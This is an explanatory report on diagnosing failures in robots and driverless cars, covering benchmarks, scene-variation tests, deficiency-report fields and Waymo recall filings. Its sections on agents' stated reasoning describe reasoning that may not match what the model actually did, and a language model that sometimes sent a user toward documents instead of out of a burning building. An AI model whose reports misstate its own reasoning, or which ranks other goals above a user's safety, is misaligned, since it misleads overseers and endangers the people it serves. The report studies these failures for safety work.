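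The team diagnosed an older model, GPT-4o, and classed 54.8 per cent of its errors as perceptual and 22.4 per cent as errors of reasoning, with the rest mixed. Many apparent reasoning errors began when the model misread the image. In one spatial question, a model confused the journal it was asked about with a poster, so it got the direction wrong. Even in task planning, the most common problem was that the model saw a movement in the video but did not understand what the person was doing.

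In the long episodes, perceptual and spatial skills accounted for 88 per cent of GPT-4o's failures. That figure depends partly on the mix of questions. In the apple episode, four of the six steps test perception or spatial reasoning, so those skills would account for about two thirds of failures even if the model were equally likely to fail at every step. If the other episodes have a similar mix, perception and spatial reasoning are still the model's weakest skills, but the 88 per cent figure overstates how much weaker they are than the others.

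The team then built BEAR-Agent, which gives a model tools including an object detector, a depth estimator, a map of how objects relate to one another, and a notebook for past events. BEAR-Agent raised GPT-5's score by 9.12 percentage points, with the largest gains in pointing, bounding boxes and trajectory reasoning. It also helped models choose where a robot should grasp, raising success by an average of 20.17 per cent in simulated tasks and by 23.4 per cent in a test with a real robot arm.

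The agent built on the diagnosis improved, including on a model the team had not diagnosed. This is good evidence that better visual and spatial information helps. It is weaker evidence about which deficiency mattered most, because BEAR-Agent adds many aids at once. Some have little to do with vision, such as the written hints about each type of task, which include which way to turn a bottle cap.

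### Changing the scene

Unlike a skill test, which consists of questions to a model, a scene-variation test requires the whole agent to act. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, varied in seven ways, one at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of the models, two of which differ only in whether they also receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist.

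| Change | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera (%) | π0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Position or angle of the main camera | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Sensor noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |

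Some of these changes are more informative about the cause than others. Moving the main camera leaves the objects and the necessary movements as they were, so the fall in success must come from how the network uses the image. A new starting pose changes both the image and the necessary movements, so the larger fall for OpenVLA-OFT could come from perception or from control.

A small drop in success can also mislead. OpenVLA-OFT coped well with reworded instructions, but this was because it largely ignored the words, not because it understood them. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks. When they changed the target, for instance from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the models tended to fetch the original object. A home robot like this might pass every test of rephrased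 requests and still not respond to "leave the knife".

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) recommends scoring whether a robot picks up any object separately from whether it picks up the one named. When objects were placed in unfamiliar positions, the robots' grasping remained much more reliable than their choice of object. A single success rate would not have shown this difference, and a developer might have spent months improving the robots' grip when it already worked.

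*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides 270 simulated scenarios evenly among six suites, each designed to test one capability: visual perception, understanding of instructions, general knowledge, spatial reasoning, action reasoning, and combining several skills. Each suite varies the factors its capability depends on and keeps the rest of the task as constant as possible. The 12 models tested succeeded on 32.9 per cent of tasks like those in their training and 7.2 per cent of tasks unlike them. Spatial reasoning had the lowest average success rate, at 13.0 per cent.

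Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that changing one factor can alter the demands on several capabilities. Moving a cup behind a jug, for example, makes the cup harder to see, changes its relation to other objects, and requires a different reach. Scores from different suites are comparable only if the suites are equally hard in other respects. A low spatial score therefore shows that a model does badly on tasks built around spatial relations, but not that spatial reasoning is its weakest capability.

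### Removing one condition from a failed run

These tests produce averages, but an investigator usually has a particular failure to explain. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, ask how much the risk of failure would fall if one visual disturbance, such as fog or poor light, were absent:

Δ(*k*) = risk with all the disturbances present − risk with all except *k*

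Directly measuring how much each disturbance changes the risk takes many runs from the same starting point, with and without that disturbance. The team instead trained a separate model to estimate this from one camera image and the instruction. The model represents the scene and the disturbances separately, so the team can, for example, set the part for fog to zero and recalculate the risk. The team trained and tested the model on 2,500 simulated runs for each of two robot models.

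In one result, poor light and a shifted camera were each enough to cause most of OpenVLA's failures. When both were present, removing only the poor light cut the estimated risk by 0.04, and removing only the camera shift cut it by 0.19. Removing both cut it by 0.86, close to the measured reduction of 0.85. An investigator who removed them one at a time would therefore have underestimated the effect of each.

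When a real robot arm had to put a cube in a bowl, near-darkness raised the failure rate by 0.96, fog by 0.56, blur by 0.24 and an extra object by 0.04. The estimates were all within 0.03 of these figures. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model asked to score the same disturbances, detected the extra object but greatly overestimated its effect on this robot, scoring it 0.35.

However, Sobolewski and colleagues compared their estimates with average failure rates for each combination of disturbances, so they have not shown that the method does what it was meant to do, which is to give the right estimate for an individual run. The method also covers only disturbances that the developers have labelled in advance, and it identifies a triggering condition, not the specific deficiency. For example, fog changes only the image, so a large effect from fog implicates perception in a broad sense, but a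 developer would still need to find out whether the robot had lost track of the cube, the bowl or its own gripper.

### Changing one sentence

Changing an agent's instructions can show whether it lacks a capability or has ranked a goal badly. In *Before We Trust Them* (AAAI symposium, 2026), Han, Seo and colleagues gave language models six kinds of navigation problem, including drawing routes on text maps, judging turns from a series of photographs, and choosing a way out of a burning building.

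Some dangerous mistakes were not visible in the overall success rates. GPT-5 succeeded in 93 per cent of runs on a map with unknown squares between the start and the goal, but some of its failures involved diagonal moves, which the rules forbade. In the simple version of the fire problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in all 100 runs. In the harder version, the user mentioned important thesis materials elsewhere in the building, and the model chose the exit in only 67 runs. In 32 runs it sent the user towards the documents, and in one it sent the user to a server room that the scenario had never mentioned. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the exit every time.

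Gemini 2.5 Flash always found the exit when nothing competed with that task, so most of these failures look like wrong priorities rather than a capability deficiency.

The study shows the value of a paired test better than it measures the risk. Han and colleagues used no robot and ran the same prompt 100 times, so the result describes only one situation. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Han and colleagues write that GPT-4o refused to answer safety-critical prompts, but their table lists it at 98 per cent on the harder fire problem.

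### What the agent says about itself

Some vision-language-action models write a few sentences of reasoning before they move. This reasoning is reliable evidence of a cause only if it reflects how the agent actually chose its action, even though it seems to supply the missing plan. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls such reasoning faithful and distinguishes it from functional reasoning, which improves the agent's performance.

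Alpamayo is a family of driving models. An annotator compared its written reasoning in 200 scenes before and after a stage of training that rewarded accurate driving. The later version often predicted a better path even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse. The relationship between the quality of the reasoning and the quality of the path was inconclusive, and one annotator's judgments are weak evidence for a general claim, but they give an investigator little reason to trust the written reasoning.

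Testers need to check more than whether the text agrees with the action, because the text may still be a rationalisation of a choice the network made in some other way. This is possible even if a car outputs "the lane is blocked, so I will move left" and then moves left. Foutter and colleagues describe a stronger test, in which the tester overwrites the reasoning. If the tester changes "keep lane" to "turn right", a faithful model should turn right. Testers can also edit the scene. If the stated reason for a lane change is a fallen tree, the car should stay in its lane once the tree is removed.

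*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes an earlier study that corrupted the reasoning text of a robot model called DeepThinkVLA. Changing the objects named in the text affected what the robot did, but changing the order of the steps or the spatial terms had little effect. For that robot, "I will pick up the bowl" is therefore some evidence about which object it was aiming for, but "first the bowl, then the cup" is hardly evidence of a plan.

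*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a model depends on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to act. A larger change from the original action indicates greater dependence on the missing text. The action changed notably little when the model had to act with no reasoning at all. The paper suggests this was because developers had built the model from one that acts without reasoning.

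Signals from inside the network are not an obvious substitute. When Sobolewski and colleagues replaced features from a separate image model with OpenVLA's internal activity, their method's average error for single disturbances rose slightly, from 0.095 to 0.104. Covering parts of the image and watching how the chosen action changes may be more useful. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this technique to estimate how much irrelevant parts of a scene influence a robot, and found that the estimate predicted how well the robot coped with new conditions. For example, covering a poster on the wall could show developers that it affects how a robot reaches for a pan, which a written explanation would be unlikely to reveal.

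### From a low score to the cause of an accident

Suppose a robot's underlying model does badly at pointing to parts of objects, and the robot later knocks a pan off a stove. The low score does not establish that the robot failed to locate the handle, because studies disagree about whether skill scores predict performance. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested models on four basic skills and three complex tasks, and reports that weak skills severely limited performance on the tasks. But in *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same simple method to turn 24 general or specially trained models into robot controllers, and found that general ability poorly predicted how well they controlled a robot. Training a model on one of seven relevant skills, such as pointing or judging depth, also did not guarantee better control.

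The two findings are compatible. A robot that can't locate a handle will struggle to grasp it, so the skill can be necessary but not sufficient. In the second study, the team also retrained every part of each model on robot data, and the resulting controller may not have used the skill in the form the test measured. Zhang, Chen and colleagues identified the visual part of the models as the main bottleneck, which agrees with BEAR's emphasis on perception. A model can therefore answer questions about images well even though its vision is poorly suited to controlling an arm.

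A low score can also reflect a flaw in the test. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark quality now limits what researchers can infer from results.

Even an accurate score measures a tendency that is present in successful runs as well as failed ones. For example, developers might save the camera image from each of 200 grasps and have the robot's model point to the handle in it.

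| | Grasp failed | Grasp succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Model pointed to the wrong place | 8 | 72 |
| Model pointed to the handle | 12 | 108 |

In this invented example, the model was wrong in 80 of the 200 images, including those from 8 of the 20 failed grasps. That error rate is a serious weakness, but the robot failed in 10 per cent of grasps whether the model was right or wrong, so the weakness does not help explain the failures.

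If the failure rate had been much higher when the model was wrong, the case would be stronger but not settled, since dim light could both hide the handle and make the gripper slip. The developers would then need an experiment on the robot itself. They could recreate the accident with a cold pan and run it many times to see how often the robot fails when nothing has changed. They could then put a bright sticker on the handle, which makes it easier to find without altering the grasp or the route. They should also try the sticker on the stove beside the pan, to check whether any new object changes the robot's behaviour.

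Suppose the robot fails in 30 of 100 unchanged runs, 5 of 100 with the sticker on the handle, and 28 of 100 with it on the stove. If the handle sticker never causes a failure of its own, it prevented about 25 of the 30 failures, so there is about an 83 per cent chance that the original accident would not have happened with an easily visible handle. That is a reasonable basis for reporting a perception deficiency as the probable cause. If the sticker had made no difference, the result would be harder to interpret, because the network may not have learned to use stickers.

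Extra training is a less precise way to diagnose a deficiency. Xiao and colleagues collected demonstrations of tasks that all their models had failed, trained one model on them, and raised its score on separate test scenarios by 72.4 points. But a demonstration teaches everything the task requires, including what to look for, where to reach and how to grip, so an improvement does not show which of these the model lacked.

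### Whether to keep intermediate outputs

Developers could avoid some of this work by building agents that produce readable outputs between seeing and moving. The main argument for these outputs is that they make tests like CanTest's possible. After an accident that nobody can safely repeat, a record of them may be the only evidence of what went wrong inside the agent.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a design showing that an agent can have some structure without being fragile. A planner reduces the instruction to a skill and an object, and separate "what" and "where" modules use the result. Rewording the instruction affects only the planner, so a developer knows where to look if the robot misunderstands a request. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, changes in lighting, background and sensor noise each lowered the design's score by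 less than two percentage points.

When the camera moved, the same design's success rate fell by 78.8 percentage points to 9.8 per cent, so separating the modules made some failures easier to locate but did not prevent them. Any fixed set of outputs can also discard information that later stages need. For example, a planner that passes on only the word "cup" omits how full the cup is. Written reasoning also takes time. In *Fast ECoT*, a variant that saves time by reasoning in parallel with acting was generally less faithful.

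The most serious objection is that a readable output may have little to do with the action. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes how the plans robots write can differ from what their movements bring about. An investigator who trusts an unfaithful plan may blame the wrong capability more confidently than one who has no plan to read. Some diagnosis is possible without such outputs. Sobolewski and colleagues' method needs no access to the inside of the robot's network, but it can't identify a disturbance that nobody labeled.

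On balance, intermediate outputs are worth keeping for agents that could injure someone, provided the developers show that the agent depends on them. Checking this in simulation takes little effort. If the planner outputs "cup", a tester can change the word to "bowl" and see where the arm goes. If it still goes to the cup, investigators should not use that output to explain an accident.

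## What a deficiency report should contain

A diagnosis is useful only once it reaches someone who can change the agent. That person has to reproduce the behaviour, find its cause, judge its extent, fix it and prove that the fix worked. Much of the information they need exists only at the scene, and some of it disappears within hours, for example when floodwater drains away or a car receives new software overnight. Anyone who can't fill in a field should write "unknown", because a blank doesn't show whether anyone looked.

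### Enough detail to reproduce the behaviour

The entry for observed behaviour should describe what the agent did, in order, with times, speeds and distances, and leave out the explanation. For example, "The robot drove into a closed glass door at 1 metre per second without slowing" is better than "The robot didn't see the glass door", which is a diagnosis. The first description remains true even if the developers later find that the robot detected the door but classified it as open.

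A report should have a separate entry for expected behaviour, so that readers know what a repair should achieve. For a driverless car, "stop before deep water" is incomplete, because a car that stops in a junction follows the rule but creates another hazard. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars blocked junctions during a storm in November 2026, apparently because they could not or would not drive through water. A better entry would be "stop before deep water, clear of junctions, or take another route".

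For the glass door, the triggering condition might be glare. The report is more useful if it also describes similar situations that the agent handled well. If the same robot stopped for the same door on a cloudy morning, the developers can investigate the lighting first.

The report must also identify the software. In a 2025 recall, Waymo precisely identified the affected software as fifth-generation versions before the driverless release of 7 November 2024 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). One version number is not enough for a robot that runs on a large learned model. *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* (Ando, 2026, preprint) warns that changing the prompt, the map or the library of ready-made skills can alter what such a robot does, so the report should give the version of each. It should also state whether the agent was inside its ODD. If it was outside, the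 developers have to ask why it didn't detect this.

Developers also need logs, and preferably a scenario they can replay. If the repaired robot turns away from the door earlier than the original did, its camera will point at things the original recording doesn't show. Developers therefore need enough measurements to rebuild the scene in a simulator or on a test floor, including the position and movement of everything nearby, the light, and the state of the ground. Ando recommends basing this evidence on time-stamped records of the robot and its controller, because labels that people add afterwards are less reliable.

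### A suspected capability and its rivals

A report should name the capability that its writer suspects is deficient, cite the evidence, and state a level of confidence that the evidence supports. No standard supplies a scale for this, but three levels would be enough. A cause is "confirmed" if the failure disappears over repeated runs once developers have corrected the capability's output. It is "probable" if logs show that the capability's output was wrong when the failure happened and nothing earlier explains the error. It is "possible" if the behaviour only looks like what such a deficiency would produce.

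A deficiency report should list rival explanations beside the suspected one, each with a test that could rule it out, because one failure can have several possible causes. For example, one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic until something briefly hid the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car may have forgotten the officer's last signal, which would be a memory deficiency. It may instead have remembered the signal but treated the officer's disappearance as permission to go, which would be a decision deficiency. Or it may have misread the signal before the officer disappeared.

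Engineers could distinguish between these explanations in simulation, first by keeping the officer in view throughout. If the car still moves off too soon, it probably misread the signal. If it waits, they could hide the officer again but restore the signal to the car's memory. If the car now waits, the orginal failure was that the signal had dropped out of its memory. If it moves off, the signal was still in memory and the car made a bad decision. A report that lists the explanations and describes this test saves the next engineer from working them out again.

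### How often, how badly, and what to do meanwhile

A report should give the frequency of a failure as a rate, preferably per time the agent met the triggering condition. It should also say how many places and dates the failures came from, because seven failures by seven cars entering the same closed lane on the same night may show only that one lane is difficult.

A report should have two entries for severity, one for what happened and one for the worst that could credibly have happened. For example, an empty car that drives into a flood injures nobody, but it could have been carrying a family.

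Operators depend most on the entry for the interim measure, which describes what protects people until the repair is ready, such as a lower speed, a human supervisor or a restricted scope. The entry should state who applies the measure, where, from what date, and how they will know if it fails.

Finally, the report should specify a test that the repair must pass before the report is closed. The developers and whoever checks their work should agree on the test before the repair begins, because otherwise the developers can choose one that their repair happens to pass. By the 3/*n* bound, about 300 independent encounters without a failure would support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters. The test should also include harmless situations, so that a robot can't pass by refusing to move.

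### The Part 573 form

A company that recalls vehicles or vehicle equipment in the United States describes the defect to NHTSA in a Part 573 report. NHTSA publishes these reports, so they are among the few detailed public accounts of how driverless cars fail. The form covers only some of the information a developer would need.

| Field of a deficiency report | Nearest field on the Part 573 form |
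|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | Description of the defect; chronology |
| Expected behaviour | None |
| Triggering condition | None of its own, but often part of the defect description |
| Software version and ODD | Model, production dates and descriptive information |
| Frequency with its denominator | Number of units and estimated percentage with the defect |
| Severity | Description of the safety risk |
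| Suspected capability, evidence and confidence | Description of the cause |
| Rival explanations | None |
| Logs and a replayable scenario | None |
| Interim measure | Description of the remedy programme |
| Test for closing the report | None |

The form, like the courts' test for a defect, suits parts that break one at a time. For software, the estimated percentage with the defect is nearly always 100, so it doesn't measure how often the code causes trouble.

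The form does usefully identify the affected population, give a dated chronology and set out the remedy in public, which a purely technical report might not. The chronology helps establish even simple facts. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) presents Waymo's flood recall as a response to a car stranded in Atlanta in May, but Waymo's chronology dates the decision to 24 April, after a flood in San Antonio.

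In two of its 2026 recalls, Waymo left the field "Description of the cause" empty. Its engineers may have every log and a firm diagnosis, but regulators, other developers and the public have only the filing. A cause can still appear elsewhere on the form. In the remedy field of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, on cars that passed stopped school buses, Waymo wrote that new software corrected a tendency to prioritise moving so as not to impede other vehicles.

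### Two other templates

IEEE 1044 (current version 2009), a standard for classifying software anomalies, is a more general model. It records failures separately from the defects that cause them and links the two. This would suit robots and self-driving vehicles, because one deficiency can cause many failures and one failure can have several causes. The standard also records the version in which a defect was found and the version in which it was corrected. But its defect types include "logic", "data" and "interface", which describe mistakes in code and documents. A robot that fails to recognise people on crutches may have no faulty line of code, so its developers would have to add types such as perception and memory.

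In a preprint on evidence gathered before an accident, Ando proposes that every paper on a robot include a short "deployment-evidence card". The card lists the robot's body, the site, the number of trials, how often and why people intervened, the slowest response times, the update status, the fallback mode, and the known exclusions from the conditions of use. Researchers write "not measured" for anything they did not measure. Ando argues that a missing measurement does not mean the robot failed, but that readers should know the limits of the evidence.

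A completed card would give someone writing a deficiency report a baseline. If a robot fails in dim corridors and its card shows that nobody tested it in dim light, the gap is probably in the testing as well as in the robot. Ando would also widen the ODD into a "site envelope", which includes working routines, network quality and the limits of what the model can interpret. A hospital robot can be within its mapped area but outside this envelope when the lifts are overcrowded. Ando reports no trial of the proposal, but suggests testing it by checking whether robots with better evidence at the start of a pilot later need fewer interventions.

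### The car that detected the flood

An outsider can learn only part of what happened from Waymo's flooded-road recall filing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, dated 6 May 2026, Waymo wrote that on 20 April an unoccupied car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected potentially "untraversable" water, meaning water too deep to drive through, and went on at reduced speed. The filing leaves out what happened next. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*, the flood carried the car away, and Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio.

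The car probably detected the water, since it slowed down for it. The likeliest problem is therefore how it responded. This reading is consistent with Waymo's description of the defect, in which a car on a faster road may "slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane.

Perception could still have been at fault, though. Detecting water is easier than judging its depth, and the word "potentially" suggests that the car was unsure. It may also have detected the water too late. The distance at which it first detected the water would help more to identify the cause than anything in the filing. From 40 mph (about 18 metres per second), a car braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 40 metres to stop. If the car detected the flood at 100 metres, it had plenty of room to stop, and the fault lay in what it did next. If it detected the flood at 25 metres, it would have reached the water even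 if it had braked immediately.

The restriction to faster roads suggests another possibility, that Waymo's software treated the water as less dangerous than stopping, because a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind. If the car also estimated the depth correctly, its priorities were wrong and it had no capability deficiency.

On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This scope restriction kept cars away from floods but did not change what they would do if they met one. NHTSA marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" in its reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and required an amended report describing the remedy. It is unclear whether Waymo has since filed one.

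Even with the restriction in place, a Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company paused its service there, Engadget reports. A Waymo car in Austin made the opposite mistake in early May. According to FOX 7 Austin, it blocked a street at water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble. Making the cars more cautious around water would have fixed the problem in San Antonio but worsened the one in Austin.

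Press accounts from the autumn describe new software, with CultureMap San Antonio mentioning faster weather alerts, better floodwater detection and changes to navigation. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) highlights the ability to detect floodwater, which is an odd remedy for a car that had already detected it. Waymo may have meant detecting water from further away or judging its depth, and the navigation changes may be the important part. Without a stated cause, nobody outside the company can tell whether the update addresses the 20 April failure. Waymo was still relying on scope restrictions in late November, when it suspended its Bay Area service before a storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

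### The flooded-road filing rewritten

The table below restates Waymo's filing as a deficiency report. "Known" marks facts from the filing or, where noted, from the press. "Inferred" marks conclusions that the facts support but do not prove. "Missing" marks information that a developer or regulator would still have to obtain, though Waymo may hold it privately.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
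| Observed behaviour | On 20 April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit, an unoccupied car detected potentially untraversable water, slowed and went on | Known |
| | The flood swept the car away | Known (press) |
| | Speed, and distance from the water at first detection | Missing |
| Expected behaviour | Stop before the water, clear of junctions, or take another route; cross water that is shallow enough | Inferred |
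| Triggering condition | Deep water across a lane of a faster road | Known |
| | Depth, current, light and rainfall | Missing |
| Software version | Fifth- and sixth-generation ADS, before the operational changes of 20 April | Known |
| | Software release number | Missing |
| ODD | The car was inside its approved scope, since Waymo excluded such conditions only afterwards | Inferred |
| Frequency | One event | Known |
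| | Number of encounters with flooded faster roads | Missing |
| Severity | Nobody aboard; possible loss of control | Known |
| | Passengers could have drowned | Inferred |
| Suspected capability | Decision: the car responded too weakly to water it had detected. Possible, on the evidence of the chronology alone | Inferred |
| Rival explanations | The car misjudged the depth; it detected the water too late; it ranked a collision from behind as the greater danger; nobody had specified a response | Inferred |
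| | Evidence to rule any of them out | Missing |
| Logs and scenario | Sensor records, planned paths, and a model of the road and water | Missing |
| Interim measure | Weather controls and map changes on all 3,791 affected vehicles from 20 April | Known |
| | A car entered a flooded street in Atlanta after the measure began | Known (press) |
| Test for closing | Waymo's own criterion | Missing |

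The confidence rating is only "possible" because the chronology is a summary, not a log. Waymo could likely raise it to "probable" in an afternoon by publishing the distance at first detection and the car's estimate of the depth.

Total trips and miles would not supply the denominator missing under frequency. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives more than half a million trips a week and over 170 million driverless miles. Nearly all of those miles were dry, so neither figure shows how often the fleet encountered a flooded road.

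To test whether the deficiency is fixed and the report can be closed, Waymo could rebuild the San Antonio road in simulation and vary the depth, light, speed and distance until it had at least 300 independent encounters with deep water. A second set of encounters, with shallow water like that in Austin, would have its own limit on needless stops. The simulated water would first have to match sensor records from real floods, because otherwise the test would show only that the car can handle simulated floods.

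### Recognition, prioritisation or both

The construction-zone recall concerns more events, and Waymo updated the filing once it had a remedy. The June version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. Six happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones into lanes under construction.

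Waymo wrote that its cars entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. This wording allows three diagnoses. The cars may not have recognised the zone, which is a perception deficiency. They may have recognised it but entered to avoid something less dangerous, which is a deficiency in how they prioritise hazards and needs a different repair. Or they may have had both deficiencies, in the same event or in different ones.

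The chronology narrows down the cause a little. In it, Waymo wrote that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, and it repeated the "and/or" only for the Bay Area. The triggering condition was also a sign at a ramp in Phoenix but a gap between cones in the Bay Area. These would be better as two deficiency reports, with the Phoenix one naming perception and the Bay Area one leaving the cause open.

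Engineers could investigate what caused the Bay Area events by replaying them in simulation with the zone correctly labelled from the start. If a car then stayed out, its failure to recognise the zone was a cause. If it still drove between the cones, they could run the simulation again without the other hazard. If the car then kept to its lane, it had wrongly prioritised avoiding that hazard over staying out of the zone. Waymo may have done something like this. In June it wrote that freeway restrictions would last until it could identify and address the root causes.

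The updated filing, which NHTSA dates to 2 July, has a fuller remedy, but it still contains the "and/or" and the cause field is still empty.

| | 17 June | 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the cause | Blank | Blank |
| Remedy | Software to avoid construction zones and detect when the car is in one, plus unspecified operational protocols | Better recognition of zones, higher priority for them, lower speed when in doubt, better response to emergency vehicles, more remote assistance |
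| State of the repair | Waymo promises an update once it deploys the remedy | Waymo began updating cars on 16 June and finished by 29 June |
| How Waymo corrected new cars | "Latest scope of operation" | "Latest software release" |

The last row records the change from a scope restriction to a repair, though its wording is easy to mistake for boilerplate. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and by 30 July was reopening the service to the public, beginning in Phoenix.

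The July version is a much better account of what Waymo changed, but not of why. The changes address both suspected causes, which is sensible when people are at risk and the diagnosis is uncertain. But nobody will know which change worked if the intrusions stop, or which problem remains if they continue. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), mentions neither cause, so anyone who reads only that letter would not learn that the diagnosis was uncertain.

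Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, reported no collisions or injuries, and had no remedy ready beyond keeping the cars off freeways. These events may have a new cause. Investigators could have compared them with separate diagnoses for Phoenix and the Bay Area, had those been made.

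### What a confident mistake costs

Because developers act on a diagnosis, a wrong one can do more damage than saying the cause is unknown. In a hypothetical test, a car encounters deep water 100 times. It misses the water in 4 encounters. It detects the water in the other 96 but drives in anyway in 16 of those, or one in six.

| Repair | Floods missed | Floods detected but entered | Total entered |
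|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Halve the misses | 2 | About 16 | About 18 |
| Detect every flood | 0 | About 17 | About 17 |
| Halve the entries after detection | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A team that blames detection could spend a year building a perfect detector and prevent only about three of the 20 failures, because the car would still drive into one in six of the floods it detected. A modest improvement in the car's response to floods would prevent eight. If the closing test measured detection instead of entries into water, the team would close the report because the detection rate had risen from 96 to 100 per cent, even though most of the failures would remain.

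Stating a cause confidently also discourages people from collecting other evidence. An operator who reads "cause: poor detection" will save camera images of water and may not save the car's planned path. The report should therefore keep the observed behaviour separate from the diagnosis, and the test for closing the report should measure the behaviour, so that the team can find out if the diagnosis was wrong.

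### When several companies share one robot

Waymo develops its driving system, runs the service and owns every affected car, so its engineers can fetch a log or change the software without asking another company. For many robots, these roles are split among several organizations. For example, a hospital might lease a delivery robot from a manufacturer that licenses the robot's vision-language-action model from another company.

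Suppose that robot hits a patient on crutches one night. The hospital knows half the corridor lights were off. The manufacturer knows it had lowered the camera's frame rate to save the battery. The model's developer knows its training images contained few people on crutches. Any one of them could write a plausible report blaming its own part or, more likely, somebody else's, but the report would be incomplete without what the other two know.

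The hospital should usually report to the manufacturer first, because the manufacturer chose the model, sensors and body and can test them together. The hospital should send the observed behaviour, the conditions and any recordings, and can write "unknown" under suspected capability. The manufacturer adds the versions and logs and tries to reproduce the collision. If the failure persists at the full frame rate, the manufacturer passes the scenario to the model's developer. The hospital needs an interim measure at once, perhaps no deliveries on that corridor after dark, and shouldn't have to wait for the manufacturer and developer to agree on a cause.

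All three should work from one report with one reference number, and each entry should show who supplied it. If each kept a separate report, the developer might close its own after retraining the model, even though the hospital's robot still runs the old version. The report should stay open until the repaired version has passed the closing test on that model of robot and has reached the hospital.

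If the model is deficient, the information also has to reach every other manufacturer that uses it, because they may have the same problem. Only the developer knows who they all are. The Part 573 form has similar fields for car parts, covering the component's maker and tier of supplier and the companies that bought the equipment. Waymo left them blank, as it had no buyers to list. A version for robots would list the manufacturers that received the model and include a request that each test the scenario on its own machine, since a camera mounted half a metre higher might remove the problem or make it worse.

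Confidentiality can limit what a report includes. Hospitals can't freely share video of patients, and a model developer may refuse to describe its training data. Recreating the incident in simulation avoids some of these problems. The manufacturer can send the developer a simulated corridor with the same lighting and a simulated person on crutches, and the developer can report how the model behaved without disclosing how it trained the model. Contracts should specify who keeps the logs, for how long, and how quickly each company must hand them over, because each has a reason to delay after an accident.

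## Whether the repair removed the deficiency

A reported failure can stop even though the deficiency remains. Suppose a home robot drives into a glass door. Its developers could mark that door on the robot's map, which prevents collisions only with that door. They could restrict the robot's scope by keeping it out of rooms with glass doors. Or they could improve its perception until it detects glass doors it has not encountered before. All three changes stop the robot from hitting the reported door, but only better perception removes the deficiency.

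| Repair | Evidence that it worked | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the recorded failure | The robot stops when developers replay the original run | It hits any other glass door |
| Restrict the scope | Location records show that the robot stays out of the excluded rooms | Someone installs a glass door in a permitted room |
| Improve the capability | The robot stops at new glass doors and does everything else as well as before | It meets a kind of glass that the tests left out |

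Restricting the scope is often the right first step because it is quick. Waymo barred its cars from flood-prone roads the same day one of them drove into a flood. Deciding whether to lift a restriction is harder, because once it is lifted, people depend on the repair. Waymo's cars returned to freeways with new software in June 2026, for example, and by the autumn they were again driving into closed lanes.

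### Replays, new cases and regression tests

To check a correction, developers rebuild the recorded scene in a simulator or on a test floor and run the new version in it. One success is weak evidence if the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. If the old version fails in only 3 of 10 replays, it would pass five in a row about 17 per cent of the time without any repair. Developers should therefore measure how often the old version fails before they test the new one. Even if the new version passes every replay, the results cover only one scene. CanTest's repair rates are similarly limited because they come from trips on which the robot had already failed.

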